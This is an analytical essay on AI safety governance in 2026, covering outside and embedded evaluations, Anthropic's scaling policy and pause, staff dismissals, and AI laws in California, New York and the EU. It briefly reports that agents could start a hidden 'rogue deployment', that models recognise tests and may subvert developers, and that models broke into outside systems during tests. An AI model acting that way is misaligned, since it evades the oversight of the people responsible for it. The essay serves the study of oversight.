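In this kind of review, the company chooses the claims and the reviewer responds to them, but a reviewer can also start with the danger. METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

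According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR did not report that this had happened, and starting a small rogue deployment falls far short of keeping one going or doing serious damage with it.

Still, METR's conclusion is less reassuring than Anthropic's "very low", partly because they asked different questions. Anthropic asked whether sabotage by its models was likely to contribute to a catastrophe, while METR asked whether the models could take an early step towards one. Both answers can be right, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's would not know that the models could take that early step.

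Studying four companies together also makes it harder for one company to claim that a question it won't answer is unreasonable, if its three competitors have answered it.

### Reviewers inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often got access to a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo adds that nobody testing a final model could have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

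In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with a team from METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

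OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access. The assessors instead received the access OpenAI thinks each assessment needs. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far of its kind. It can set its own priorities within that run but can't follow a problem into another run.

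Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking four claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that thorough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), every developer must be able to make these claims with confidence to continue safely. The third claim can be no more reliable than the fourth, because a company can say that no model has attempted subversion only if it would have noticed an attempt.

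The terms of these reviews have varied a good deal.

| Review | What the reviewers could use | What the company controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, interviews | METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist | METR found the report's redactions reasonable |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | No redactions |
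| METR on the pace of research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not public | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, and has to confirm what employees say before Apollo uses it | Two reports planned |

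A veto is a serious limit even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who knows that a harsh report may never appear has a reason to soften it. Readers cannot tell whether that happened. Anthropic's policy does not allow such a tight restriction in a full external review, so presumably neither side regarded the October review as one.

An unusual rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish important information from a researcher only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The right to disclose a refusal makes the rule less harmful than it first appears, because it would be damaging to reveal that OpenAI would not confirm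 what its staff said. But employees may say less if they know the company will review their words for approval.

A reviewer's independence depends on money as well as access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. That reflects well on Goodfire, but a reviewer has an obvious conflict of interest if the company it is reviewing might one day buy it.

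Reliance on one organisation is a less obvious problem. METR has done many of the published reviews described here, and it is one of the evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it has a blind spot, all its reviews will share it. Greenblatt has suggested letting any sufficiently secure and independent group apply to review a risk report. Groups could show they were serious by putting down a large deposit or collecting signatures, or a government could appoint them. Their members might have to agree not to take money from AI companies for five years. More reviewers would mean more chances of a leak, and companies will raise this objection.

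Another concern with embedding, raised by Greenblatt, is that staff might share less bad news with one another if an outsider who could publish it were in the room. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if companies give their findings little weight.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal view, thinks talk of auditing is premature because an auditor needs definite claims and agreed ways of checking them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the claims AI companies make about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

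On this view, outsiders should first produce evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they could. Competitors could then copy methods that work, which is hard now because companies rarely share them privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have more reason than company employees to want caution, could join in. Anyone could also judge how good the evaluators were, which is not possible when an evaluator publishes only a verdict, because readers can't tell whether the evaluator was rigorous, careless or overly friendly.

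The last of these arguments is the strongest because it applies even to people who trust METR. Outside review is meant to free readers from having to take a company's word. If the reviewer publishes only its conclusion, readers have to take the reviewer's word instead. That is an improvement, since the reviewer has less to gain, but readers are still no better able to judge the evidence.

Cotra admits that perfect openness is impossible. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and published a report but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader of the report could interpret the evidence about as well as its authors.

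Six weeks later METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, but the assessment could not meet that standard. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

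Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety concern, because publishing a way to speed up AI research might speed up everyone's. But a company would also want to withhold this information for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. Publishing the redacted material after a fixed delay would help with both the safety and the commercial concern. The field moves so quickly that details valuable to a rival today will probably be worth very little in two years, and outsiders could then check whether METR had read the evidence correctly.

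## Deciding whether to proceed, and who answers for the decision

Outside reviewers can criticise a safety argument, but the company developing the model decides whether to train, use or release it. At Anthropic, two people make that decision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if it could not keep the risk acceptable, but it still delayed its next model nine months later.

### Who decides at Anthropic

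Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, its own specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude is a questionable reviewer here because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

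The report and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board therefore normally hears about a decision after the executives have made it. A director who disagrees has to get the company to reverse a plan already under way, which is harder than withholding approval. The board has more control over the policy itself, because any change needs its approval, and it must consult the Trust first.

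The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, decides what the policy means, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Another organisation might divide these jobs among several people. If it is unclear whether a model meets a threshold, the same person interprets the threshold and approves the release. This makes it clear who is responsible, but a mistaken interpretation may go uncorrected until someone else in the company notices it and objects.

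OpenAI's 2025 framework follows a similar pattern. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and the chief executive or their appointee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required that the committee be able to halt a release, so OpenAI cannot remove that power by rewriting its framework.

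Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval of its response plans to "appropriate" internal bodies. It gave three examples, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Several councils may catch more mistakes than two executives, but an outsider could not tell from the framework which body would make the final decision.

### When rivals' models are part of the argument

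Anthropic's board and Trust must both approve a risk report only when a particular argument plays a major role in the company's decision to continue. The argument is that AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk across the industry, but Anthropic's own marginal risk is small. The report must then also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

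An extra check is sensible here, because companies can use marginal risk to justify almost anything. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and there is a 2% chance each year that terrorists will use one of them to cause a catastrophe. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorists would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk was close to zero, and none would accept responsibility for the 2% risk that remained.

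The argument is much weaker for misalignment. If each of the five models has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5). Withdrawing one model would reduce this to 7.8%, so each company adds about 1.8 percentage points, nearly all of its own 2%. The existence of other dangerous models is therefore a weak excuse for adding that risk.

The extra vote also depends on how the executives describe their own case. If they rate the absolute risk as low, as Anthropic did in August, they don't need to argue from marginal risk, and the board and Trust don't get to vote.

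### The promise to stop

Many people understood Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, as a promise to stop if necessary. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic cannot keep up with its own safety procedures.

Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader, so that it applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Many people still thought Anthropic's promise to restrict itself was binding, and Anthropic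 did not correct them.

Version 3.0 removed the promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the most demanding measures are among the recommendations. It did not weaken the safeguards already in place. But it now starts from looser future requirements and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strict ones and could relax them if rivals did not match them.

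Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic also cited the political climate, which had turned against regulation, and the likelihood that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

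### The case for dropping it, and the case against

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. He wanted companies to build safeguards sooner, to test rules that governments could later adopt, and to reach more agreement about the risks. He argues that a voluntary pause was never the main aim. He thinks the old policy did some of this well. Defending a model against jailbreaks takes work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared reason to do it.

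Karnofsky thinks the later stages of the policy had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights against state-backed thieves by then without a pause that could last for years. Staff could try measures that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. A company in this position also has a strong incentive to decide that its model has not reached the threshold.

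He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone else to stop. For a long time, a company may be unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous, and he expects most people would see a pause during that time as a false alarm. He can imagine a future in which a unilateral pause is the best way to warn people, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

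Karnofsky is right that a badly designed promise can do harm. But a company that waits until the danger arrives to decide whether to stop will be deciding when the commercial pressure is greatest. Avoiding this was one of the main reasons for writing a framework.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred an honest explanation to using the exception, which they thought would have rewarded Anthropic for understating its marginal risk. They also valued the new risk reports and safety goals. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, because it will lose less public trust by doing so. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing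 anything comparable in return. They suggest some easy commitments that Anthropic could still make, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a set level of capability.

Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing what remains as "no commitments, only statements of intent". He accepts that Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, and thinks admitting the experiment has ended is better than pretending it still works. But he had valued the old promises because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter, and some people had relied on them when making important decisions.

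Williams and Freund were less worried than some critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the world lost little when Anthropic dropped its promise to do so, but people also have less reason to trust the promises that replaced it.

### Two developers and a pause

Anthropic's central argument is that it faces a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. An invented example with two developers, A and B, shows how this works. Each has a business worth 10 points and chooses whether to pause or continue. If only one pauses, it loses 7 points of business to the other. A catastrophe would cost each company 100 points. The chance of one is 2% if both pause, 6% if one pauses and 10% if neither does. For each company:

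payoff = value of the business − 100 × chance of catastrophe

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets −3, B gets 11 |
| A continues | A gets 11, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 3 more points by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get nothing, although each would have gotten 8 points if both had paused.

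A gains 3 points by continuing because it keeps 7 points of business and takes on 4 points of extra risk. A fine of more than 3 points for continuing would make it better to pause. Pausing would also be better if customers and recruits favoured the careful company enough to reduce its loss of business from 7 points to less than 4. The same is true if the companies thought each chance of catastrophe was twice as high, because pausing would then avoid 8 points of risk and lose 7 points of business.

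So far, the example counts only the companies' own losses. If the rest of the world would also lose 10,000 points in a catastrophe, a lone pause that cut its probability by four percentage points would be worth 400 points to everyone else, far more than the 7 points the company would lose. The collective action problem explains why a company might not pause alone, but it doesn't justify that choice.

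To justify continuing, Anthropic needs the stronger claim that pausing alone would not make the world safer. It argues that this is so because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Suppose this is true and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10% unless both companies pause. If B continues, A should continue too. But if B pauses, A now gets 8 points by pausing and only 7 by continuing. The companies no longer need a fine to make them pause, because each prefers to pause if it is confident the other will.

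With these numbers, A would have to be more than 87.5% sure that B would pause. If A had five rivals and was 95% sure of each, the chance that all five would pause would be only 77% (0.95^5), assuming they decide independently. By Anthropic's own reasoning, then, a way for companies to check that their rivals have stopped would be very valuable. Karnofsky doesn't find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down as well.

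Competition can also push companies towards safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this would reduce the 7 points that a careful company loses.

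Amodei concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence in exchange for safety practices he considers "woefully inadequate". Whether he is right depends on how much Anthropic's example improves other companies' safety and how much its progress speeds them up, and nobody has measured either.

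### What the policy required at the research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the AI research threshold in its policy. The policy did not require it to stop, but called for ambitious research on security, a complete record of critical development work, systematic alignment tests, red-teaming that outperforms the company's bug bounties, and risk reports with outside review. Most of these are also goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

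Nonbinding goals can still put pressure on a company. Anthropic shares its roadmap with all its full-time staff and promises to try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. In February it was only moderately confident of meeting its red-teaming goal, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so almost three months early. However, the company chooses its own goals and judges whether it has met them, which is a weakness. Its goal for security research, for instance, was to launch ambitious projects, which a company can do without becoming any more secure.

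The industry recommendations at this threshold are much stricter. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither state-backed users nor malicious insiders could use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic says it cannot commit to all of this alone.

The policy does promise a delay, if one is needed, in two situations: when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model at this threshold can make a strong safety argument. In the second situation, Anthropic must match those competitors' protections before continuing.

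The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay if a rival is close behind and has weaker or unknown protections, which is the more likely situation. Uncertainty about rivals therefore favours continuing, whereas uncertainty in a safety case counts against the developer.

According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced that it had met the threshold. It also warned investors that, as it used Claude to speed up its work, it might lose sight of some processes, and that any group of people might find them hard to understand and control. If METR is right that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by July, the company had perhaps been working in those conditions for four months before the announcement.

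### The pause of 30 November

Amodei announced two measures in his essay of 30 November, and some reports conflated them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Separately, Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The headline *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) does not make clear whether the six weeks applied to the release or to pretraining.

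As described, the first measure covers only general release. Anthropic could still use a new model internally or offer it to selected customers, and people could keep using models already released. The pretraining delay covers one stage in the development of one model, so research and further work on existing models could continue. The delay probably matters more for the research threshold, because a company can speed up AI research without releasing anything.

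*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks to improve its alignment and security, which it had decided were not good enough for its next generation of models. It was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He thinks those companies usually lead Chinese models by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. A commenter on the post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety.

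Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has also proposed legislation to control the pace of development.

Smaller slowdowns had happened before. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or pausing some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping".

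The criteria for those teams are a good model for a longer pause, because they let everyone tell when the work is done. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend the November delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company will therefore judge for itself whether it has done enough to resume.

OpenAI and Anthropic already use automatic stops on a much smaller scale. Fortune describes an OpenAI monitoring system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has built a similar tool, which blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Such stops are easy for companies to accept because a false alarm does them very little harm. A promise to stop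 developing a model for months is harder to keep, even if the reasoning behind it is the same.

Anthropic has not yet written either of its November measures into its policy, and the July version was still in force when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development.

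The November pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can stop without having promised to. But Anthropic chose when to pause, for how long and on what terms, so the pause doesn't show what the company would do if stopping threatened its position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was facing growing criticism from former close allies in AI safety at the time, and that its shares jumped on the news. A short pause may hurt a company less than the collective action argument assumes, though one day's share price is weak evidence and investors may have been reacting to something else.

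### Staff who object

Employees often know about a problem before the board does. Anthropic promises them a way to report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, and a choice of recipients that must include an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must investigate promptly, update the board every quarter on all reports, and tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that seriously affects safety. It also promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

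The policy requires that at least one board member receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same decisions and probably has more power over the career of anyone who complains.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

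The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the two public accounts, which may both be partly true. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator information it needed. Anthropic's promises might not protect someone who did that, because they mainly cover reports of policy breaches and public criticism, and a company can punish the misuse of confidential information as a separate offence. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help. So would having an independent person review any dismissal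 that involves contact with an evaluator, because otherwise the company investigates a dispute in which it has a stake.

The dismissals could discourage employees from reporting problems, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will report it is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. Just over five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced that METR and three other groups would assess its work from inside the company. Those assessors will depend partly on what employees are willing to tell them.

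## Turning company frameworks into law, and the charge of regulatory capture

California and the European Union now give some of the companies' voluntary promises legal force, and New York will do the same on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires a regulator to accept a company's safety argument before the company releases a model. Critics blame this on the industry supplying the template for its own regulation. Defenders of the laws answer that legislators needed some template, and that it is easier to strengthen an imperfect one than to start from nothing.

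### What the three laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

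New York's RAISE Act was stricter before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts. The final Act also lacks the legislature's original ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

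The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Most large Western developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

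| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, with no minimum revenue |
| Published | Framework; a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessment | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed |
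| Sent to the authorities | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Confidential quarterly summaries | The full framework, and a report on each model that explains why its risk is acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
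| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

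The penalties differ far more than the duties. California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in under 11 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A small fine may still have some effect, since a company trying to reassure customers and investors will not want a public lawsuit over safety.

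### What legislators took from the companies

The companies' own documents already covered most of the topics that California requires in a framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards, review before release, outside assessment, and the security of model weights. In the law's findings, the California Legislature describes publishing a framework as an established industry practice but adds that not all developers report enough to protect the public.

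Legislators then added duties that companies had little reason to impose on themselves, such as deadlines for reporting incidents and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally.

The EU's code comes closest to a safety case. Before release, a signatory must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies proceeding and lists the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. The signatory also agrees to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, though it sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

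### Whether a regulator can reject a bad argument

A British oil platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case, and nuclear regulators can also withhold permission. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses but sets no minimum for them. The Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, but not for having a weak one. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

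This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because vague promises reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose one company promises to run blocking classifiers on all traffic, while another promises "appropriate protections". If a faulty setting switches off the classifiers for a group of users, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, the first company has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that it has not.

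The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. All but one of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, nobody reported injuries and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. California's reporting duty therefore probably didn't cover those break-ins, although they were among the most informative safety failures of the year.

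New York has more room to tighten its rules because its new office can write regulations. The state will charge large developers to pay for the oversight. The office could demand more specific frameworks, but under the Act developers do not need the office's approval before a release.

The European Commission comes closest to being able to reject a safety argument. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But it would normally use these powers after release, and a recall does little once anyone can download the weights.

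### What "regulatory capture" means

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it governs at the public's expense. In 1971, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies and the public sometimes want the same rule, so a critic has to show that a company's influence made the law worse, not only that the company supported it.

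In AI, people use "regulatory capture" for three complaints that need different evidence. The first is that companies wrote weak rules for themselves. The second is that they want costly rules that will shut out rivals. The third is that they have narrowed the debate to catastrophic risk while deciding how much of that risk everyone else must accept.

### Weak rules, written by the companies

Critics can point out that legislators copied the frameworks' main weakness, which is that each company chooses its own thresholds. Companies once did this voluntarily. Now they do it by law, and can tell the public that they are regulated. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls a race among a few unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes, and notes that the company proposing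 the rules is winning that race.

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how companies influence policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, and 10 influence through academic research. The interviews are useful evidence about how influence works, but they record what experts believe and cannot show that any particular law would have been stronger without the companies' influence.

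The European record provides a better test because some of the companies' requests are available. Model providers made them in a confidential joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is now in the German parliament's lobby register. They said several provisions went beyond the AI Act, threatened trade secrets or diverted safety staff into paperwork, and they called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line". The table compares some of their requests with the final code.

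| What the providers asked for | What the final code does |
|---|---|
| Remove large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks | Leaves it off the list of four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Make outside assessment optional | Requires it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator |
| Drop checks on whether a company follows its framework, or at least make them yearly instead of six-monthly | Keeps a check, normally every year |
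| Limit evaluators to access through an API, the interface that ordinary software uses | Allows an API as one way to provide access |
| Remove the measures on protecting stored model weights | Keeps security requirements for weights |

The companies got much, but not all, of what they wanted. Even their success on discrimination is ambiguous, because the independent experts drafting the code had already asked whether to remove it. The record better supports a charge of substantial influence than one of control, but it covers only part of the lobbying, since model providers had their own workshops with the drafters.

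The charge of regulatory capture is weaker in California. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis lists three advocacy groups and no AI companies as the bill's sponsors. The bill followed SB 1047, a stricter proposal that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts to work out a policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Companies could have influenced the veto, but people who wanted stronger rules wrote the replacement.

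Defenders also argue that governments had to borrow from companies because hardly anyone else knew how to test a frontier model. There is a lot of truth in this. A legislature that invented its own biology test in 2023 would probably have written a bad one, and advances in models would have made it obsolete within a year or two. But the lack of outside expertise is a reason for a government to hire experts, as New York plans to do, and to tighten the rules as they learn, and it doesn't justify denying a regulator the power to reject a plainly inadequate framework.

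### Costly rules that keep rivals out

The second complaint assumes instead that the rules are demanding. Safety paperwork costs roughly the same whether a company is large or small. If it costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.01% of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion and 5% from one that brings in $100 million. The large company might willingly accept the expense because it burdens smaller competitors more.

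Rules can be harder still on developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers cannot filter what users ask, watch for misuse or recall a model after release. The providers' European paper warned that open-source developers could not meet one proposed licensing duty.

Sceptics also see a commercial motive in warnings about danger. Scientific American reports that Anthropic called for a pause shortly after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion, and days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. It had also declined to release Mythos publicly, saying the model was too good at finding software flaws. Such warnings can also advertise a product. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that people have accused the company of hype and regulatory capture for this kind of advocacy.

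Much of this complaint doesn't apply to the American laws. A start-up with $100 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, even if it trains an enormous model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, so it doesn't ban them from releasing weights openly. The complaint applies more to the EU, which has no revenue exemption and a lower computing threshold, although the code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply.

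The lobbying record is also hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude rivals through expensive rules. In Europe, the providers asked for fewer audits, fewer reports and less outside access. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues likewise worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation. A company might support strict rules for its own advantage, but companies' attempts to make rules cheaper to follow are better documented.

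### Other harms, and who chooses the risk

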